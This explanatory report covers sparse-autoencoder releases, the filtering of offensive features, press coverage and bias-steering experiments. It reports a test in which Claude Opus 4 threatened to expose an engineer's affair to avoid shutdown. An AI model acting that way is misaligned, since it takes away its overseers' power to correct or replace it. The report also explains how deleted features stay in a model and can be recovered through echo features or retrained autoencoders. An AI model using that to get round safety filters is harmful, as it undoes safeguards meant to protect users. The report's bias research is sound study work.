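Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, removed some features before it released its autoencoders for Meta's Llama models. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (December 2024) reports the share of features removed as approximately 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

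The drop from 30% to 3.5% is not evidence that the larger Llama model had fewer harmful concepts, because both figures include dead features, which hardly ever activate on any text. Goodfire did not publish how many of the removed features were dead and how many were harmful. If an autoencoder has 100,000 features and 28,000 are dead, a company that deletes those and 2,000 harmful ones removes 30% of the total, even though fewer than 3% of the working features were harmful. The number of dead features depends heavily on training. In OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, 7% were dead, and Goodfire got far more dead features when it trained on a broader mixture of text.

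Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. Goodfire traces them to LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of real chatbot conversations on which it trained the autoencoders. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct the model's activity on the training text, so the features Goodfire deleted partly reflect what people had typed into chatbots. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an outsider's release, covers all 64 layers of a Qwen model but used only coding text, so it probably contains few features for slurs, even if the model recognises them well.

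Goodfire says on its safety approach page that its filter targets harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours, but does not mention stereotypes or protected groups there. A feature for racial slurs would presumably count as harmful, but it is less clear whether the filter would catch one linking Muslims to terrorism, especially if its label sounded like a news topic. Goodfire gave no count of either kind of feature.

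In the hosted tool, Goodfire also filtered the sample passages, the text that users typed and the model's replies. People who downloaded the autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B and ran it themselves had no such filter on the replies. The main safeguard in the downloaded file was that Goodfire had removed "toxic features" before release, according to its model card.

Safety researchers could email Goodfire to ask for what it had removed. The company said it evaluated these requests carefully but gave no criteria for approval, so a sociologist who studies online abuse, for example, could not tell in advance whether she qualified as a safety researcher.

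Goodfire also thought open autoencoders were a small risk because leading open models did not seem capable enough to make a meaningful difference to dangers such as biological weapons or persuasion. That argument is reasonable for those dangers, but it does not apply to racist abuse, which even a weak model can write. By February 2026 Goodfire had retired its demonstration interface and its API, which let other people's programs use the features. This did not affect copies of the autoencoder that people had already downloaded.

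### Why the concept stays in the model

Deleting a feature from an autoencoder does not change the model. Steering tools such as Goodfire's add the reconstruction error back before the model continues, so it works from the full activation, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Suppose a company deletes feature $i$ and the other features keep their values. The reconstruction loses $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, and the error gains exactly the same amount:

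$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i) = \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} + f_i\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the earlier toy example, feature A supplied (2.4, 3.2) of the activation (3, 4). Without A, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is (3, 4), so the model still continues from (3, 4) and can recognise and write everything it could before. Users lose the label and the control because the concept is now part of the error, which has no labels.

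A filter may also miss duplicates. Goodfire often found "echo" features, which activate on similar text. These are unsurprising because the training penalty is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength. Goodfire found that turning up a single echo usually produced the associated behaviour, while preventing the behaviour often meant turning down several. A company that deletes two of three near-identical features for abuse may therefore leave users able to steer the model towards abuse with the third. Deng and colleagues found a related asymmetry when they tried to use steering in training. They could not reliably steer a model towards correct reasoning, so they used steering to generate examples of bad output instead, noting that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones".

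Someone who has the model's weights can also train a new autoencoder. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) describes one that took about four hours on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The result is probably cruder than a laboratory's version. At the reported speed of about 5,440 tokens per second, four hours yields at most 78 million tokens of activity, whereas Alibaba used 500 million for its Qwen autoencoders. A rare stereotype might not appear often enough in the smaller sample to get its own feature, but common slurs probably would if the sample were ordinary web text.

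Removing a feature still keeps visitors from opening a page of abusive text by accident, and it denies a ready-made control to people who would not bother to build their own. Anyone who wants to test whether the feature leads to unfair treatment also loses that control, unless they apply for it and the company agrees.

### Neuronpedia

Goodfire's autoencoder is now available on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model features. Its listed sources also include OpenAI, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and a team at Fudan University. Visitors can read the text examples that activate a feature most strongly, search feature labels for a word or jump to a random feature. For some models, they can also enter their own text and steer the model.

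Neuronpedia added Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, with machine-written labels, and enabled steering on 22 November, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It was therefore already offering much the same service when Goodfire closed its own interface. Neuronpedia gives Goodfire's public file as its source, so visitors presumably get the reduced set of features. But its page for the autoencoder has no notice that features are missing or that the examples may offend.

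Goodfire's deletions for Llama 3.1 8B matter even less here, because Neuronpedia hosts other teams' autoencoders for the same model. One set comes from Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen, who reproduced OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona" in open-weight models. OpenAI published examples for its feature in GPT-4o, but outsiders could not experiment with the feature itself. Visitors to Neuronpedia can use the reproduction to steer Llama 3.1 8B and see the result.

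The labels for offensive features are plain. One GPT-2 feature is labeled "negative or offensive language and comments". Another feature has two labels from different language models, "words related to profanity or inappropriate language" and "terms related to professional or profane contexts", and Neuronpedia shows both with the name of the model that wrote each. Users can upload their own label or request a new one from a machine, so outsiders can correct a label, which they cannot do in a published appendix. Some features have no label, so a word search will not find them.

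Labels can also change after publication. In November 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote many of its labels for Google's Gemma 2 models using a newer labelling method. Anyone who quotes a label that mentions race or religion should therefore record its date and the model that wrote it. Anyone can download the site's data, including labels and feature pages, so old versions may survive elsewhere even if Neuronpedia corrects or removes a page.

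Feature browsers are mostly for researchers, but some tools are for the people a model is describing. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* introduces a dashboard, built by researchers at Harvard, that displays what a chatbot infers about a user's age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. It shows these sensitive categories, which a filter might well have hidden, so that people can see what the system assumes and how this shapes its answers.

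### Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope

In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope, a release of 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The autoencoders were trained on text sampled from the models' pretraining data. Most of the sets are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The model card for one of the largest sets describes only numerical files, with four arrays for each of 48 layers and 131,072 features per layer. Those files contain the feature directions but no labels or top examples. Users could steer with any feature but had to work out what it represented until Neuronpedia added a browsable version for at least one of the models in May.

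Deng and colleagues report filtering out only extremely large activations, most of which came from the first token of a text, because these make training unstable. They do not report deleting any toxic features, and they use such features in their own experiments.

Alibaba relies on a prohibition instead. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. Their paper and the Qwen model card both forbid using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research. They also forbid generating and spreading harmful information that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values", including pornographic, violent and discriminatory content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear legal liability.

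Anyone who wants racist text for its own sake can ignore the notice, but it creates a problem for honest researchers. To measure whether a feature produces stereotypes about disabled people, a researcher has to make the model write some, and may want to print a few in a paper. The ban on harmful content does not clearly exempt this, and the project's owner has the final say on how to interpret the notice.

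Google's Gemma Scope is a similar set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 is its successor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the released weights of both in its tests and notes that both suites exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text and the padding between texts. Like Alibaba's filter, this exclusion is unrelated to offensive content, and neither would remove a slur in the middle of a sentence.

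### Toxic features as a detector

Alibaba's main example of a use for offensive features is finding toxic text. Deng and colleagues took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and set aside 1,000 per language for testing. They ran the rest through Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and counted a feature as active on a text if it was active on any token. Each feature then got a score:

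$$\Delta_f = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{clean})$$

A feature active on 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.80. One active on 95% of toxic texts and 90% of clean ones would score only 0.05, since it mostly responds to something that all texts share. The researchers kept the best one to ten features in a layer. Their detector flags a text as toxic if any of these is active, so a moderator can see which feature and word triggered the decision.

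In English the detector reached an F1 score above 0.90 on both models. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, a detector that flags 450 of 500 toxic texts and 50 of 500 clean ones has precision, recall and F1 of 0.90. The reported scores come from the layer that did best on the test texts, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. But the researchers could usually pick that layer, or one nearly as good, using only the earlier texts.

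The even split between toxic and clean texts exaggerates the detector's usefulness more. Suppose the detector in the example screened 100,000 comments, 1% of them toxic. It would catch 900 of the 1,000 toxic comments but also flag 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. A platform could use it to choose comments for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

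Features chosen on English text also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They worked less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. If a laboratory used English examples to decide which features to remove from a public tool, its filter would probably have the same weaknesses, and Amharic speakers would be more likely to come across abuse in their own language.

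The detector kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the original examples, so the search needs very little data, which helps moderators. But the same comparison of toxic and clean texts also finds features that someone could amplify to make a model's output more toxic, so a laboratory cannot release the features for detection without also making this use possible.

Deng and colleagues also used features to improve safety training. They looked for safety-related features that were not active on any example in the existing training data, had a language model write new prompts to activate them, and paired each harmful prompt with a refusal. Qwen3-8B scored 77.75% for safety accuracy when trained on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones, compared with 71.75% when trained on 8,000 ordinary examples. This score averages performance on harmful and harmless requests.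 The whole gain came from harmless requests, of which the model wrongly refused 20.5% instead of 34.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

### What each tool shows and withholds

| Tool | What is visible | What the developer removed or left out | Stated reason | Who can obtain the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 | 65,536 features, with passages from The Pile | The rest of the 16 million features | None given | OpenAI offered no public access |
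| OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 | Full suite to download, with code | No removals reported | Not applicable | Already public |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B | The features that remained after filtering | About 30% of features, including dead ones | Harmful content, mostly graphic and criminal | Safety researchers, on request |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | Downloadable autoencoder; Goodfire's own interface and API closed by February 2026 | About 3.5% of features, including dead ones | Harmful content, mostly graphic and criminal | Safety researchers, on request |
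| Neuronpedia | Features from many developers, usually with labels and examples, and steering for some models | Goodfire's set arrived already reduced | Goodfire's reasons, which the page for its autoencoder does not mention | Site data is public; Goodfire controls its removed features |
| Qwen-Scope | Autoencoders for seven models to download | Activations of extreme size | Stable training | No features reported as withheld |
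| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Autoencoders to download | Start, end and padding tokens | Technical preparation of the data | No features reported as withheld |

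## How the press and other researchers responded

In March 2021 OpenAI disclosed that a neuron in CLIP was active for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which would have made an easy headline. Of five articles about the research, three mentioned the neuron, but none put it in the headline or attacked OpenAI over it. Reporters covering the 2024 releases on Claude and GPT-4 wrote even less about offensive concepts. Companies drew more criticism when a user found an offensive result in a product, or when outsiders published figures suggesting that models valued some people's lives above others'.

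### Coverage of CLIP

Many reporters focused instead on CLIP's tendency to identify an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. TechNewsWorld wrote that this gave "some ammunition" to people who distrust computers with jobs such as driving, while Gizmodo called it "less a failing of CLIP" than a sign of how complicated the model's associations were.

Boing Boing's *OpenAI discovers its visual AI can be fooled by written notes* used the bluntest language about race, calling some of the associations "crudely racist" and reproducing OpenAI's passage about them. But the writer credited OpenAI with "doing the right thing" by examining its model, and instead criticized Google, saying it had "pushed out" the researcher Timnit Gebru after she co-wrote a paper raising similar concerns.

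In Fortune, Kahn (2021) listed the gorilla, immigration and Middle East neurons late in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you* and presented them as proof that the method could uncover hidden biases. He also quoted Gabriel Goh, the lead researcher, as saying "you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model". Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) treated bias as a problem the research might help to fix and gave no offensive example. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* briefly mentioned the immigration and terrorism neurons and left out the gorilla one.

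Only HotHardware's *OpenAI's Complex Visual AI System Tripped Up By Stray Text* had bias in its headline. The writer described CLIP as "perhaps being a little bit racist", then mostly blamed the internet, where bias still exists. This was generous to OpenAI, which had chosen and curated the training data.

The five articles included only some of OpenAI's caveats. Kahn and The Decoder mentioned the missing San Francisco neuron. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI was still deciding whether to release larger versions. None of the articles repeated OpenAI's most important warning, that the biases would probably remain when other developers adapted CLIP for their own uses, sometimes with nearly invisible effects.

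In Fortune's article, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said he thought a relatively small number of extra training examples could break a bad association. He meant examples designed for that purpose, so he did not contradict OpenAI's announcement. But someone who read only the article would think the problem easier to solve than the announcement suggested.

### Coverage of Claude and GPT-4

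When Anthropic published its research on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, its summary for non-specialists listed racist claims about crime among the features. Reporters mostly wrote about other things. A New York Times report, republished by Deccan Herald, mentioned features for San Francisco, lithium, deception and gender bias, and described how researchers had made Claude flatter its users. *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024), published in Time, listed bias and toxic speech but used insecure computer code as its detailed example.

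The Golden Gate Bridge feature was more popular. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* described it and its neighbours, which included Alcatraz and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. The New York Times podcast Hard Fork interviewed the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson about the experiment that made Claude keep mentioning the bridge. Willison (2024), the programmer who later wrote about OpenAI's feature viewer, picked out some "delightful" passages on flattery, including one about a feature for sarcastic praise.

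Anthropic put its list of offensive features in an appendix, but this cannot fully explain the lack of interest, because the racist claims were also in the summary. A chatbot that describes itself as a bridge is funny and easy to describe, whereas readers cannot see a feature's effect from its label. They would need to read what the model writes when the feature is turned up, and Anthropic left that text out. The calm reception is therefore little evidence of how the press would have treated a page of racist abuse from Claude.

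The coverage was favourable but cautious. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT who had reviewed a summary of the work, called it a hopeful sign. The New York Times report also warned that there was no guarantee companies would use such findings to make their systems safer. Perrigo reported Anthropic's caution that it had found only a small part of what was in the model and did not yet know whether adjusting the features would reliably improve safety.

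Chris Olah, who led the research, hoped it would turn "controversial questions that people argue about" into subjects for more productive discussion. Hardly anyone discussed the racist features, so that hope went largely untested for racism.

OpenAI's release about GPT-4 the following month gave reporters even less to react to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* gave the examples of human flaws, price increases, machine-learning training records and a topic in algebra. The technical paper included the offensive features that OpenAI's researchers had found in GPT-2.

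Laboratories' own reports sometimes lead to alarming headlines. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, complained that news outlets covered this "with dramatic flair" even though the scenario had made the threat inevitable. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that hiding such results would breed mistrust, but that frightening headlines didn't help much either. The test was of the model's behavior rather than a concept inside it, and blackmail makes a more dramatic story than a feature label.

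### Google Photos

The association behind CLIP's gorilla neuron had already caused a scandal in a consumer product. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, found on 28 June 2015 that Google Photos had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas".

Alciné complained on Twitter. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that a Google executive replied, "This is 100% not OK", and that the company said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Google promised to recognise dark-skinned faces better and to be more careful with the words it applied to people. In the meantime, it stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

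The block was still in place eight years later. For *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023), reporters collected 44 images of people, animals and objects and searched them with four companies' apps.

| App | Result of searching for gorillas | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most, including cats, kangaroos and lemurs, but no monkeys or other apes |
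| Apple Photos | Only images containing the word, such as Gorilla Tape | Found most, but few primates |
| Amazon Photos | A wide range of primates | Similarly broad results |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing |

The reporters also tested Google Lens, a tool that identifies objects in photographs, on a photograph of a gorilla. It did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that the software could recognise gorillas even though Google had blocked the label. In this respect, Google's fix resembled Goodfire's deletion of features from its autoencoders.

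A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, had supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". Few people need to search for gorillas, and a single mistake repeats an old insult. In a post quoted by Business 2 Community, the researcher Abeba Birhane objected that the companies had removed the categories instead of dealing with the root cause.

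Mitchell's argument is convincing for the first months but weakens with time. Two former employees blamed the original error on a shortage of Black people in the training photographs and on too little testing by staff. Google says it has since diversified its data, but users could not check whether this had worked while the block remained. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google's and Apple's software could now tell primates from people, but that the companies still feared for their reputations.

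Later accounts made the companies look worse than the test did. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) said that Google "has not fixed anything", although the reporters had shown only that the search was blocked. Business 2 Community included Amazon among the companies that had disabled the label, but Amazon's app had returned too many primates. The test results may also be out of date, because ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reports that Google has since added a search feature based on its Gemini models.

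Google's reputation suffered more than OpenAI's, and Alciné told The New York Times that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." Google's product attached a slur to a real person in his own photo collection, while OpenAI described a neuron in a research model and reported no victim. People had good reason to be angrier about Google's case, however it came to light, so the contrast does not show that admitting a problem protects a company. A fair test would compare two similar harms, one announced by the company and the other exposed by a user.

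### The value of a life

The strongest political reaction was to a finding about models' choices, not their internal features. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of choosing the first. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible. For two outcomes, 1 and 2, the chance that the model prefers the first depends on the gap between the averages, $d = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, and on the combined variance, $v = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$:

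$$P(\text{model prefers 1}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The researchers also converted utilities into "exchange rates" between lives. In a simplified version, the utility of saving $N$ people from group $g$ is $a_g + b\ln N$, where $a_g$ reflects the model's preference for the group and $b$ its sensitivity to numbers. Saving one person from group A is then worth the same as saving this many from group B:

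$$R = e^{(a_A - a_B)/b}$$

If $a_A - a_B$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 0.5, the rate is about 20 to 1. If $b$ is 1, the same preference gives only 4.5 to 1. A model whose choices depend only weakly on how many people are saved can therefore produce a shocking ratio from a modest preference.

In the published chart, GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life at roughly 20 times an American life. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium applied the method to newer models and to race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from terminal illness an eighth as much as saving Black people, and GPT-5 valued saving white people a twentieth as much as saving other groups. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated races and sexes roughly equally.

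#### Political reaction

Arctotherium called the Claude models "extremely woke" and urged the US Department of Defense to test models' values before adopting them widely. Pirate Wires republished the results as evidence of political bias. In Slovakia, Statement's *Are AI models racist?* called the original study's results "more than disturbing" and wrongly reported that the models had "admitted" to violating impartiality. The researchers had inferred the exchange rates from many separate choices.

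Anthropic has faced accusations of political bias for other reasons. The Blaze's *Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, slammed by Elon Musk for anti-white responses* covered a user's screenshot in which Claude summed up white pride in one word, "Racism". 404 Media reported that Anthropic has defended itself by citing studies that found its models not "uniquely politically biased". Neither episode shows that the exchange rates caused Anthropic's political difficulties.

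#### Dispute over the method

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the finding itself. When they gave GPT-4o the option of answering that it had no preference, its answers valued lives equally across countries. They also gave five leading models survey questions on social and political opinions, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

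Arctotherium's figures also depend on the question. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, white people counted for far less than other groups when the choice was about curing terminal illness, but for about half as much when it was about years of healthy life. GPT-5's answers treated countries almost equally when the question was about deaths. To save money, arctotherium tested the models without letting them reason before they answered.

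A model may choose the neutral option, "no preference", because its developers trained it to, and still favour one group when it has to rank job applicants. Forced choices can reveal such a bias, but they are poor evidence for a ratio as precise as 20 to 1. Most of the political reaction took the ratio at face value, so it is better evidence of how people respond to a striking number than of how the models would behave.

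The reaction also does not show that openness harms a laboratory, because the developers had not published the figures themselves. It does give laboratories some reason to fear publishing similar figures about their own models, but staying quiet would not have helped here, since anyone with access to a model and a little money could run the test.

### Trust and unpublished findings

News coverage is a poor measure of trust. A reporter can praise a laboratory's honesty in an article that still makes readers less willing to use its chatbot. To measure trust, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups that use the same chatbot. One group would learn of a bias from the developer, another would learn of it from an outside critic, and the third would not be told. The researchers could then compare how often each group followed the chatbot's advice. The comparison between the first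 two groups matters most to a laboratory that expects outsiders to find the bias eventually. A loss of trust would not always be bad, since people should rely less on a biased system for decisions that the bias affects.

Coverage is also limited to what laboratories chose to publish. If a company has ten offensive findings and releases the six it expects people to take calmly, a calm response to those six is almost no evidence of how people would react to the other four. The public record therefore probably makes disclosure look safer than it would be if laboratories published everything.

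A finding about Google's Nest security camera is a rare example of one that the company did not announce. Years after the Photos scandal, internal testing showed that the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the error before customers could use the product. The public found out because someone who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times. Google may have kept quiet for fear of another scandal, or because companies rarely announce faults they have fixed before launch.

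## Experiments on whether these concepts affect a model's behaviour

A concept's label and top examples do not show whether it changes how a model treats people. A laboratory that publishes nothing else can alarm readers about a feature that has no effect in normal use, or reassure them that a model is fair merely because nobody found an offensive feature in it. Three recent studies looked for effects on behaviour using hospital notes, mortgage applications and questions about stereotypes, and their results show how easily a laboratory could make either mistake.

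Some studies match a model's features to concepts without testing whether those features affect its behaviour. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, then used 665 short prompts to match its features to eleven concepts, such as marriage, class and duty. Their method can show which themes the model learned, but it includes no steering or ablation.

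### A feature for Black identity in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, with about 16,000 features in the layer they examined. They took one discharge summary for each adult patient who identified as Black or white in MIMIC-III, a large database of hospital records. They then recorded the highest value each feature reached in each summary and trained a simple classifier to predict race from those values.

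In both models, the most useful feature for this prediction was one for African-American ethnicity. In random pairs of summaries, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, this feature's peak value was higher on the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The passages that activated the feature most strongly included the words "Black" and "African American", as well as conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). But mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police also activated it. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

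To test for an effect on behaviour, they gave the Gemma models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The prompt told the model to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain. The researchers compared the answers with and without steering, which changed the value of the race feature $r$ to

$$f_r' = f_r + \alpha f_{\max}$$

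Here $f_{\max}$ is the value of the most active feature on that input and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If $f_{\max}$ is 200 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, steering adds 6 to the race feature.

| Feature steered | Model | Outputs that named that race | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gemma 2 2B | 100% | +51 percentage points |
| Black | Gemma 2 9B | 78% | +80 percentage points |
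| White | Gemma 2 2B | 80% | −1 percentage point |
| White | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | +9 percentage points |

The results for white patients make it less likely that just any disturbance of the model would have produced more "yes" answers, but the comparison is not exact. In the middle layers, features for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers used features from later layers instead. In the larger model, they also steered the white feature 15 times as hard, with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 instead of 0.06.

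The figures of 51 and 80 points do not measure how much a patient's race normally matters to these models. Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$ on a separate set of 100 accounts, based on the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. That method favours strengths with large effects. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and trouble with the police, so turning it up may suggest violence to the model as well as race. In the larger model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points although only 78% of outputs called the patient Black, so at least a few answers changed without the model naming that race. A simpler test, which the paper does not report for belligerence, would be to write the patient's race into the account and ask the unaltered model the same question.

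None of the explanations from either steered model mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model wrote "African American" on the line for race, answered "yes", and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons. A hospital that relied on those stated reasons would have missed the influence of the race feature. But the models gave their answers before their reasons, so the reasons could not have produced the answers, and the experiment is weaker evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

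### Attempts to remove the bias

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether ablating the feature would make the models fairer. Their first task was artificial: they asked the models to invent a patient with a particular condition and to state the patient's race. They sampled 500 patients per condition and compared ablation with an added instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

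| Condition | Model | Share Black, no change | With the instruction | With the feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

For all three conditions, ablation lowered the share more than the instruction did. This is good evidence that the models relied on the feature, but it does not show that 46% is the right share. The paper treats lower as better, but a fair target would depend on how common each condition is in each group.

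The more realistic tasks used real patient notes. The researchers wrote either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They had 437 notes for cocaine abuse, 229 for gestational hypertension and 223 for fibroids. They also used 100 pairs of cases from Q-Pain, a dataset about patients who should all receive pain medication. For each version they subtracted the model's raw score for "No" from its score for "Yes", and then compared the two races:

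$$\Delta = (z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})_{\text{Black}} - (z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})_{\text{white}}$$

The gap was 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for gestational hypertension and 0.51 for fibroids, all statistically significant. If a model gives the white patient a 50% chance of "Yes", a gap of 0.15 means a 54% chance for the Black patient, and a gap of 0.51 means 62%. These biases occur with ordinary text, but they are far smaller than the steering effects. The larger model was less likely to offer pain medication to Black patients (−0.20), while the smaller one was more likely to (+0.17).

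Ablation barely helped here, even though the researchers now removed every race-related feature they could find in the layer, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. It made no difference in three of the five comparisons, and reduced the gap by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension. Ablating race-related features in five layers at once worked no better. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model much more likely to say "Yes" for white patients.

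Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a long clinical note, information about race may be spread out and entangled with medical concepts. Success on a simple task is therefore poor evidence that a repair will work in a hospital. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* similarly argues that a well-known experiment, which removed gender features from a classifier of biographies, used a task too simple to demonstrate real-world use.

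### Labels that fail on medical text

While looking for race features, Ahsan and Wallace checked the public labels on Neuronpedia and found several that did not fit hospital notes. One feature in the smaller Gemma model was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it was often active on heart-valve replacements and tube changes. Another, supposedly about highway development, responded to "bypass" in the surgical sense.

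These labels reasonably described the passages they were based on. The top examples for the vehicle feature discussed replacing parts, and none of the passages given to the labelling model were about surgery. When the researchers had a language model write new labels from clinical text, the vehicle feature's label changed to medical procedures and replacements, often involving valves.

Relabelling did not solve the problem for race. The new label for the smaller model's Black identity feature included only the term "African-American", and the larger model's added "medical conditions". Neither included cocaine, prison or gunshot wounds. A laboratory that published only the labels would have disclosed a sensitive category that looked harmless and left out the stereotyped association. Another new label linked a feature to Russian patients, but a manual check showed that it responded to ethnicity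 in general.

Labels can also make a trivial feature sound meaningful. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned the feature down and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. A laboratory that found a feature labelled as about an ethnic group would need to rule out explanations like these before announcing a stereotype.

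### Mortgage decisions without a race feature

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no race feature in Google's Gemma 3 12B and no bias in its ordinary mortgage decisions, but steering the model with information about race changed those decisions dramatically. The researchers created 1,500 pairs of fictional American mortgage applications and had the model approve or deny each application. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but the paper gives their own views.

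The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, approving only the applicant with the white name in 12 and only the applicant with the Black name in 10. So few disagreements rule out a true gap much larger than one percentage point, at least for this prompt and these names.

The researchers then looked inside the model. In each layer they subtracted the activation for the white name from the activation for the Black name, and averaged over the pairs:

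$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{Black}} - \mathbf{x}_i^{\text{white}}\right)$$

This gives a direction for race without using an autoencoder or a label. The direction's length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The model evidently carried information related to the names through most of its computation and largely removed it just before answering.

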